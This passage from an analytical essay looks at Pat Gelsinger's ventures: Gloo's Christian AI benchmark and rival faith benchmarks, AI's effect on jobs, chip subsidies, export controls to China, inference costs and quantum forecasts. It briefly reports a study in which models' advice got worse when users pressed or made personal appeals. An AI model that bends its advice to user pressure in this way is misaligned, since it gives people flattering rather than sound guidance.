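Under the Christian criteria, the average score fell by 17 points overall and by 31 in Faith. But the general Faith score had more than doubled since July. Newer models account for some of that rise, and the revised test probably accounts for a good deal too, because o3 was tested in both rounds and its overall score rose from 72 to 84. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025) still listed Faith among the models' weak areas on the general test, although its score of 79 was only a point below Health. The claim that models handle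 faith badly now depends almost entirely on the Christian criteria.

Skytland and colleagues attribute the drop to "procedural secularism", by which they mean that models avoid religious commitments, put individual autonomy and subjective well-being first, and use the language of therapy or moral consensus. In their example, a user is struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical model's answer recommends journaling, time and perhaps a therapist, and describes letting go of resentment as helpful to the person who forgives. The answer they prefer cites Ephesians, suggests prayer and a pastor as well as a counsellor, and adds that forgiveness need not mean immediate reconciliation.

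Gelsinger gave a milder diagnosis, saying that leading models "aren't built with any specific value system in mind" (Gloo, 2025). His researchers think the models do have a value system, but that nobody has acknowledged it.

Alibaba's Qwen3 came first on FAI-C with 70, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 66, ahead of Grok 4 (63), Claude Opus 4.5 (60) and Gemini 3 (60). These figures don't support Axios' report that Anthropic's models were among the highest-ranked. A developer evidently doesn't need to come from a Christian culture for its model to score well. The ranking is also a poor guide to safety, since this version of R1 did badly in the US government's security tests.

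In June 2026 Gloo tested 36 models, and the average drop in Faith was 30 points. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2 lost 4 points overall, while Anthropic's models lost 16 to 19. The average gap had narrowed, which Gloo called "genuinely ambiguous" because the set of models had changed and the judges might have changed too. One reason to suspect the judges is that they classed 39% of one OpenAI model's answers as relevant to faith, up from 24% in December, and Gloo didn't know why. GPT-5.2's score under the Christian criteria also rose from 66 to 78 over the same period.

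### Bias, or a consequence of the criteria?

Scores were almost certain to drop somewhat, because nobody told the models that the user was a Christian and the judges then looked for Christian reasoning. One model answered a question about becoming productive again with a detailed and sympathetic plan, and Gloo faulted it for omitting themes such as confession, vocation and self-sacrificial love. A judge applying Islamic or Buddhist criteria would also find things missing. The size of the drop depends on how much weight Gloo gives to each omission.

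To show that models lean away from Christianity in particular, Gloo would need to grade them by the criteria of several other worldviews and compare the drops in score. Skytland and colleagues propose such tests as future work. They also caution that their scores measure how well an answer fits a given outlook, not whether the outlook is correct.

Still, the typical answer about forgiveness takes a moral position. It recommends forgiving mainly for one's own sake, and many non-Christians would object to that. Gloo has found bias in the sense of a consistent default that users may not notice, but it has not shown that the models are hostile to Christianity.

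It also matters whether the models can't give Christian advice or just don't unless asked. Skytland and colleagues did not test this by instructing a model to answer from a Christian perspective. Kadous and Olsen ran a similar experiment for Islam, using 140 dilemmas and a scale from −1 to +1. In each conversation, the user pushed back once against the first answer. With no mention of religion, GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 after the pushback. It scored 0.73 when the user was described as a practising Muslim, and 0.87 when it also received a one-page guide to good counsel. Ansari scored 0.48, 0.53 and 0.66 under the same conditions. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general model on which Ansari runs, scored −0.26 with no mention of religion and 0.70 with the guide.

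Most of what the general models lacked was therefore information about the user and a page of instructions. If the same is true for Christianity, a church could get much of the benefit of Gloo's layer by writing its own instructions. The layer would still help people who ask a question without explaining what they believe, as Ansari's did.

Gloo reports that its tuned models score between 72 and 85 in Faith on FAI-C, while no model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scores above 60. Gloo wrote the criteria, tuned the models to a Christian outlook and ran the test. The result shows that tuning can move a model towards Gloo's criteria, but not that tuning works better than a good prompt or that users are better off.

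### The AllFaith Benchmark

Researchers from Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities took a less demanding approach. Their consortium, CEFE-AI (2026), said in its introduction that it was not trying to win converts or decide on a "single truth". In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 everyday ethical questions and checked only whether the answers mentioned religion, giving full marks for even a passing reference to prayer, meditation or a rabbi.

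Wingate and colleagues compared models' answers with what the public expected. In a survey of 1,125 Americans, people expected religion to come up in 45% to 59% of answers, depending on the topic, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*. Models mentioned it in 5% to 16%. On grief, the figures were 59% and 16%. These numbers overstate the general gap, because the researchers began with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the largest mismatch. They don't interpret the result as anti-religious bias. They want models to raise religion only when the context makes it relevant, without assuming that the user is religious.

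This is a better standard for a general assistant than FAI-C because it allows for users of any faith or none. A grieving user who reads that some people find help in prayer or from a chaplain can ignore the suggestion. The test is crude, though, because a thoughtless mention counts as much as a wise one.

The consortium also studied how models respond to people considering conversion. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) reports that nearly every model leaned towards Catholicism and against Jehovah's Witnesses, and models from Anthropic and Meta showed the least bias. Anthropic's models were also among those that lost the most under Gloo's Christian criteria. The same reticence may explain both results. If so, a developer can't fully satisfy both tests.

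### Objections from secular and religious critics

Secular critics distrust the combination of mission and business. Gizmodo mocked Gloo for putting a "tiered premium model" between people and their faith. PC Gamer highlighted Gelsinger's hope that faith-based AI will hasten Christ's return. People who don't share his motives have reason to look closely at what he counts as flourishing, although those motives don't invalidate a test.

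Many believers worry that AI will take over work that belongs to people. Pope Leo XIV warned in an encyclical in May 2026 that it could erode human judgment. Skytland and colleagues are concerned that users may place too much trust in a model that echoes their theology, because it reproduces patterns from its training data and has no authority from the church. They add that quick answers may deprive people of the slow effort through which they come to understand their faith.

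Beck has said that when people ask about God, Gloo will make sure they get an answer "our community is happy with". Pleasing the community conflicts with his own researchers' complaint that ordinary models comfort people and neglect repentance. Kadous and Olsen found that religious tuning doesn't solve this problem. When users insisted or made a personal appeal, the advice from Ansari, a religiously tuned model, got worse by almost the same amount as the advice from the general model it is built on.

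Christians also disagree about what a Christian answer is. Skytland and colleagues rely on the Nicene Creed and leave out disputed matters, including the theology of the sacraments and current political controversies. This makes the test acceptable to more churches, but it barely covers some of the questions on which members most want guidance. They apply this rule inconsistently, since they also criticise models for avoiding "sacramental or covenantal language" about relationships. Gloo's test also has a competitor. G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI and Benchmarks* (2026) introduces Michael Graham of The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, as the founder of a separate AI Christian Benchmark.

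Gloo mainly replies that every test of advice assumes some view of the good life, which is true, and that it has stated its own openly. It invites other traditions to build their versions and says that FAI-C should not certify doctrine or replace a pastor. But Gloo has not published the full question set or the models' answers, and it gives the detailed FAI-C scores only to researchers it has vetted, to stop developers from tuning their models to the test. That is a normal precaution, but it prevents outsiders from doing the checking that Gelsinger demanded when he argued that openness creates trust.

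### Jobs

VanderWeele lists both work and religious community as pathways to flourishing. Gloo made religious faith a dimension of its benchmark, but Hilliard and colleagues left job losses outside the benchmark's scope. A model can get a perfect score for advice on managing without a salary even if the user lost their job because of AI.

In September 2026, Gelsinger published the article *We've seen Silicon Valley move fast and break things* with Naveen Rao, who runs the chip start-up Unconventional AI. Gelsinger and Rao (2026) argue that every past technological disruption created more jobs than it destroyed and that AI will do the same. They disclose that Playground has invested in Rao's company and in RapidSOS, an emergency-call business they use as an example.

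Their examples don't fully support their conclusion. When Intel brought in robot dogs to check its factories for gas leaks, some safety technicians began managing the robots, but they don't say what happened to the others. Rao's company designed a chip in six months without a dedicated team and still can't hire people fast enough. For engineers in general, this is the Jevons argument again, which depends on how many more projects companies take on.

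Their argument is stronger when they point to shortages of workers. They estimate that construction for the AI build-out is short about 350,000 people this year, and an ageing population needs more care. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported Goldman Sachs' estimate that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023.

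Layoff figures don't include people whom companies never hired. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered in Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. It attributed the gap to missing hires and named AI as a possible cause. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring.

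The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Don't Panic* (2026) argues against predictions of mass job losses and notes that AI's effect on total employment is difficult to isolate. Studies so far give little support to such predictions, but they also don't show that AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed. Several suggest that young people entering office work are being hurt the most.

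Even if Gelsinger and Rao are right about the total, timing matters. Fortune (2025) made this objection to a World Economic Forum forecast of 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost ones by 2030, which covers other economic changes as well as AI. Gina Raimondo, the former US commerce secretary and a co-founder of RAISE US, warned in Fortune's *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group* (2026) that unemployment could rise enough to destabilise the country. A shortage of electricians doesn't immediately help a junior marketer who can't find work. Gelsinger and Rao concede that this transition is happening within a few years, much faster than earlier ones, and that farm families are still suffering from the Industrial Revolution more than a century later.

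## Chip factories, sales to China and the cost of AI computing

Gelsinger also expects chip factories to create jobs. When Intel chose a site in Ohio in 2022, he announced that the Rust Belt was over and the "silicon heartland" had begun. In April 2024, while he still ran Intel, he argued for subsidising such factories in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order* (2024).

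### The case for subsidies

Gelsinger said the United States and Europe made about 80% of the world's chips in 1990 and about 18% in 2024. More than half of the most advanced chips came from Taiwan. Asian governments had spent three decades attracting the industry with tax breaks, land and research money, which he said had left American factories with costs 30% to 40% higher than in Asia. An executive who wanted a good return would therefore build in Asia unless the CHIPS Act closed the gap.

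Other estimates are broadly similar. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a lobby group, found in 2020 that building and running an American factory for ten years cost about 30% more than in Taiwan or South Korea. They attributed 40% to 70% of the difference to government incentives. The gap may be smaller for customers. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's subsidised Arizona factory cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan.

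The price of a Taiwanese chip also doesn't include the cost to everyone else if supplies stop. Gelsinger told More Than Moore in 2026 that Taiwan had three weeks of energy reserves and that a brownout there would do twice the economic damage of the Great Depression. Benzinga's *Ex-Intel CEO Warns China-Induced Taiwan Blackout Could Trigger a Crisis* quotes him saying that a factory stays off for 90 days once it is switched off.

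The danger is real, but Gelsinger overstates it. When a winter storm cut power to Samsung's Texas factory in February 2021, production was close to normal after about six weeks. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade of Taiwan would cost the world about 5% of its annual output and a war about 10%. Both are smaller than the fall in world output during the Great Depression, which was roughly 15%.

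Gelsinger never thought the CHIPS Act was enough. In 2024 he also wanted permanent tax credits for factories, an immediate tax deduction for research spending, and government purchasing that favoured American-made chips. Congress restored the research deduction in July 2025 and raised the credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%. In spring 2025, on The Six Five Pod's *From Intel to Innovation*, he said the Act was only "getting us to neutral". If costs are only equal, a company has no reason to move its suppliers, so he also supported tariffs and a sovereign wealth fund, which would invest public money in companies.

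### Intel's award and what followed

In March 2024 the Commerce Department announced $8.5 billion in grants for Intel, and Gelsinger expected another $25 billion or more from tax credits. Together, the grants and credits would have covered about a third of the $100 billion Intel planned to invest in American factories over five years. The department finalised the grant at $7.86 billion in November 2024, days before Gelsinger left the company.

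Intel originally planned to start production in Ohio in 2025. Gelsinger told the Council that the site would start with a $30 billion investment and have room for fifteen factory modules. In February 2025 Intel postponed the opening of the first factory to 2030 or 2031, and Lip-Bu Tan slowed construction further that summer.

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of almost 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received. Gelsinger had already argued for public investment of this kind. Two months after the deal, he called Intel "seminally important for the nation", according to CTech. He doesn't seem to have said publicly whether he approves of the stake.

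Intel's factories are in better condition than when Gelsinger left. Volume production on 18A, the manufacturing process on which he had staked the company's recovery, began in Arizona in October 2025. According to Zuhair's *“Quantum Computing Will Pop the AI Bubble,” Claims Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger*, he admitted to the Financial Times that 18A had taken "a bit longer" than expected. By July 2026, Wccftech was reporting that AMD, Nvidia and OpenAI had chosen 18A or its successor, 14A, for future chips.

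Tan has also changed how Intel runs the business. James (2026) reports in *Intel hires former SK hynix chief Seok-Hee Lee to lead Intel Foundry* that advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit, is now a separate business with its own leader. Martin (2026) reports in *Intel CEO’s Hiring Strategy Reflects Big Bet On ASICs* that an outsider now runs the foundry's technology development.

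The new customers are evidence for Gelsinger's plan to open Intel's factories to other companies, but a company that chooses an Intel manufacturing process may not order many chips. Gelsinger had forecast that Intel's foundry business would break even around 2027. It lost about $13 billion in 2024 and about $10 billion in 2025.

### Picking winners

At the Council, the journalist Jon Fortt asked Gelsinger whether the Asian policies he admired amounted to picking winners. He said those governments had picked an industry and let several companies compete in it, and he named TSMC, UMC, Samsung and Hynix. The CHIPS Act partly fits that description, since TSMC, Samsung and Micron also won large grants.

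His history is oversimplified, though. Taiwan's government supplied nearly half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, and Gelsinger himself said the government had pushed companies to invest. He also wanted special treatment for Intel. He welcomed the Biden administration's description of it as the "U.S. champion", and in 2025 he said one of his aims as chief executive had been to make it the national champion again. Only a few companies can make the most advanced processors, and Intel is the only American one that both develops the technology and manufactures with it. That is a reasonable argument for helping Intel, but it would mean the government favoring one company over its competitors.

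He now has a more direct interest in the subsidies. He is executive chairman of xLight, a Playground company. In December 2025, the Commerce Department agreed to give xLight up to $150 million in return for shares. He told More Than Moore that xLight was the first company to receive CHIPS Act money under the current administration, and that other companies in Playground's portfolio had applied.

xLight wants to improve the machines that print the finest circuits. These make extreme-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, by firing lasers at droplets of tin. xLight would use a particle accelerator instead, in which magnets force fast electrons to give off light. Gelsinger expects more than 2,000 watts, compared with 500 or 600 in today's machines. More light would mean fewer random printing errors. He also bet Cutress that factories would be using shorter wavelengths within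 ten years. Cutress doubts it, partly because mirrors reflect such light poorly.

### Selling chips to China

In 2024, Gelsinger favored selling China as many products as possible, restricting a few technologies for security reasons, and agreeing on those restrictions with Europe and Japan. Nearly all chipmaking technology comes from Europe, Japan or the United States.

The argument for selling to China is about revenue. China buys about 25% of the world's chips, and Gelsinger said that without that market he would need 25% fewer factories. China provided 27% of Intel's revenue in 2023. Losing those sales would also make research harder to fund. Intel was spending about 30% of its revenue on research, and if it lost a quarter of its sales and kept the same research budget, that share would rise to 40%. But this calculation assumes Intel would lose the whole Chinese market, whereas export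 controls mainly cover advanced AI chips and the tools to make them.

The security case for restricting sales to China is strongest for AI chips. According to KEYT, Washington wants to stop Beijing from using American technology to strengthen its military and its AI. A chip that trains a shopping assistant can also train a military system, and the seller can't easily check how it is used after delivery. Chinese developers are also short of AI chips, as DeepSeek's founder has said. Gelsinger accepted that some technologies need a "high fence", but didn't say at the Council whether AI chips did.

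Nvidia counters that controls push Chinese developers towards Chinese chips (Fortune, 2025). Both governments have restricted sales. Washington blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, in April 2025 and later relented. Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying it. Tom's Hardware reported Huang as saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to essentially zero.

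In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the much stronger H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to Fortune (2025). The US government would take 25% of the proceeds (Capacity). But Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026) reported in May that Nvidia wasn't sure of earning anything from these sales, and that Huang said the company had ceded the market to Huawei and other local companies.

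Gelsinger doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the H200 decision. His revenue argument supports the decision, but it is weaker now because American permission to sell no longer guarantees Chinese buyers. More sales would not necessarily have kept China dependent either, since by his own estimate China's subsidies for chipmaking were already four or five times as large as the CHIPS Act.

### The forecast of a ten-year lead

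At the Council, Gelsinger said that export controls had limited Chinese factories to about ten nanometres, while Intel would soon move below two. He expected the lead of the United States, Europe and Japan to be "on the order of a decade". The nanometre figures are names for generations of technology rather than measurements, and Intel's original ten nanometres is roughly equivalent to TSMC's seven.

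It is too early to judge the claim if he meant that the lead would last ten years. If he meant that China was ten years behind, he was probably wrong. SMIC, China's leading foundry, was making seven-nanometre chips for Huawei in 2023, five years after TSMC introduced that generation. In late 2025 the research firm TechInsights found a more advanced SMIC process in a Huawei phone, though it fell short of TSMC's five-nanometre process from 2020.

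The next steps are harder because the Netherlands has never allowed ASML, the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet machines, to sell them to China. This is the best evidence for the third part of Gelsinger's policy, since American controls alone would have been much less effective. In July 2026 DigiTimes reported in headlines that the lack of these machines was holding China back, but also that the Chinese AI company Z.ai had reportedly opened a one-gigawatt data centre using only domestic chips. Huang had already said in 2025 that the assumption that China couldn't make AI chips was "clearly wrong" (KrASIA), and although he wanted permission to sell there, events have supported him.

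A lead in chipmaking also doesn't guarantee the same lead in AI. Nine months after Gelsinger's forecast, DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained on restricted versions of Nvidia's chips. Developers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them and writing better software, though this takes more electricity and engineers' time.

### Ten thousand times better

Gelsinger's target for inference has changed meaning since he announced it in March 2025. At first he said GPUs were 10,000 times too expensive for inference, according to TechPowerUp. Soon afterwards, on The Six Five Pod, he said inference had to become 10,000 times more efficient because data centres couldn't keep using more power. A year later he told Cutress that the figure, which came from his comparison with web search, was "sort of a number that I pulled out".

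Published energy figures don't support that comparison. Google said in 2009 that a search used about 0.3 watt-hours, and in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. Search has probably become more efficient since 2009, but not by a factor of thousands. The number makes more sense as a target for uses that need far more computing than a short answer, such as agents that work for hours. Gelsinger said on the podcast that reasoning might need a hundred times as much computing as ordinary language models.

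The target suits his investments. He has personally invested in Fractile and said that Playground has a stake in d-Matrix, and both companies design chips for inference. He also expects large power savings from Snowcap, whose superconducting circuits carry current without resistance at a few degrees above absolute zero. In October 2025 he said that a one-gigawatt data centre could do the same work with 10 megawatts, a hundredfold saving, according to PC Gamer's *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says 'of course' we're in an AI bubble*. In 2026 he told Cutress that the aim was a thousandfold saving. Snowcap itself claims that its switches are 25 times as power-efficient as ordinary transistors (PC Gamer).

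### Power, debt and the bubble

In October 2026 Gelsinger warned that more data-centre projects would default because "the energy won't be there", according to *Patrick Gelsinger*, a profile page that collects his interviews. A developer that borrows to build a data centre has to pay interest whether or not the chips are running. Without electricity, the developer can't rent out the chips, which lose value as newer ones arrive.

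According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, he said in the same interview that US energy capacity had hardly grown for 15 years and was now growing by only about 4% a year. He had earlier told Cutress that China was building 39 nuclear reactors and the United States none. One of his companies, Alva Energy, tries to get more power from existing American reactors.

The International Energy Agency supports the warning about power. It found that planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what local grids can support and that not all of them will go ahead, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Developers can cancel or delay a project before they borrow much, so this doesn't mean widespread defaults. A month earlier, Gelsinger and Rao had also named a shortage of people who could wire a building as an underreported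 constraint.

Gelsinger thinks AI is in a bubble. In October 2025 he said "of course we are" in one, citing the "enormous leverage" in the system, but he didn't expect it to end for several years (CTech). In November he told the Financial Times that it would last another couple of years and that a breakthrough in quantum computing might end it. By mid-2026 he thought limited energy was keeping the bubble in check, according to Summify's *Former Intel CEO on What Went Wrong, What's Next*, a machine-written summary of a podcast interview.

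Gelsinger's concern about borrowing has become more serious since he raised it. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reported that Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than they brought in. Companies of that size can survive some bad investments, but a smaller developer with one large loan and one customer is more likely to default.

Gelsinger's belief in a bubble is compatible with his gas law, which concerns how much computing people use, not whether investors get their money back. British railway investors lost heavily after the mania of the 1840s, but passenger numbers kept growing. Internet traffic also kept growing after the telecoms crash of 2001.

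His inference target, a 10,000-fold fall in the cost of computing, is harder to reconcile with today's borrowing. The owners of older chips would have to match the new prices while repaying loans based on the old ones. That could burst the bubble even if total spending on computing rose, as the gas law predicts.

### Quantum computing

Gelsinger's "trinity of computing" combines classical processors, AI chips and quantum computers. The first two would continue to do what they do now, and quantum computers would handle problems that neither can solve in a reasonable time.

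An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be a combination of both. Describing *n* linked qubits takes 2 to the power *n* numbers, which for 50 qubits is about a quadrillion. But measuring them gives only one result, so an algorithm has to make wrong answers cancel out and right ones reinforce each other. Researchers know how to do this for some problems, such as simulating molecules and breaking common forms of encryption. Gelsinger overstated the potential when he told Cutress that almost everything people can express mathematically would become computable. For many hard problems, including most scheduling problems, the known quantum speed-ups are modest.

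Gelsinger told the Financial Times in November 2025 that quantum computing would be mainstream within two years, Zuhair reports, whereas Huang had said two decades. Gelsinger also expected other technology to start displacing GPUs by the end of the decade. Zuhair takes this to mean quantum computers, but Gelsinger doesn't say so in the quoted passage, and cheaper inference chips are more likely replacements. Running a language model means moving billions of weights through simple arithmetic, which quantum computers aren't suited to and which remains the job of AI chips in the trinity.

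By July 2026 Gelsinger's forecast was less precise. He said quantum computing could reshape a range of industries before 2030 (Zafar). Other companies' timetables are mostly slower than his first forecast. According to 商傳媒's *英特爾執行長陳立武預測：量子晶片將成運算第三極* (2026), Microsoft plans a commercial quantum computer in 2029, and Peter DeSantis of Amazon expects the first small but commercially valuable ones in five to seven years. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said current machines have tens or hundreds of qubits and commercial use may need more than a million.

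These companies all sell or develop quantum technology. Intel has agreed to buy the quantum software company Classiq, according to *Intel CEO sees quantum computing as third pillar* (Liang, 2026). A 2024 survey of 32 specialists for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, provides more independent evidence. On average, they put the chance of a quantum computer that could break widely used encryption within ten years at roughly a fifth to a third. Quantum computers might become useful for chemistry sooner, but little in these estimates supports Gelsinger's date of late 2027.

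That date is close to the 2027 target that PsiQuantum, a Playground company, set for building a million-qubit machine (PC Gamer). In November, *AMD plans to invest in PsiQuantum as they team up on quantum* (Popa, 2026) reported that AMD also plans to invest in the company. AMD's interest shows that a large chip company takes PsiQuantum seriously, but it doesn't show that PsiQuantum will meet its schedule.

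### Forecasts and investments

Many of Gelsinger's technical forecasts would, if correct, raise the value of a company that he or Playground has backed.

| Forecast | Investment that would benefit |
|---|---|
| Chip factories will use light with a shorter wavelength within ten years | xLight |
| Superconducting chips will greatly reduce AI's power use | Snowcap |
| Large AI systems will switch from copper to optical links around 2028 or 2029 | Ayar Labs |
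| The first major new type of memory in 30 years is close | A start-up he has not named |
| Energy supply will limit the growth of AI | Alva Energy |
| Quantum computers will reshape industries by 2030 | PsiQuantum |

Investors back technologies they believe in, so the pattern alone doesn't show bias. Companies that compete with his also support some of the forecasts. Nvidia, for instance, plans to use optical links on about the same schedule.

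In October 2026 Gelsinger predicted that the hundred or so competing designs for AI chips would shrink to a few, because each needs tens of billions of dollars to reach a large scale (Wallstreetcn). He deserves more credit for this forecast because it works against his own interests. If he is right, some of the inference start-ups he has backed will probably fail or sell themselves to larger companies.
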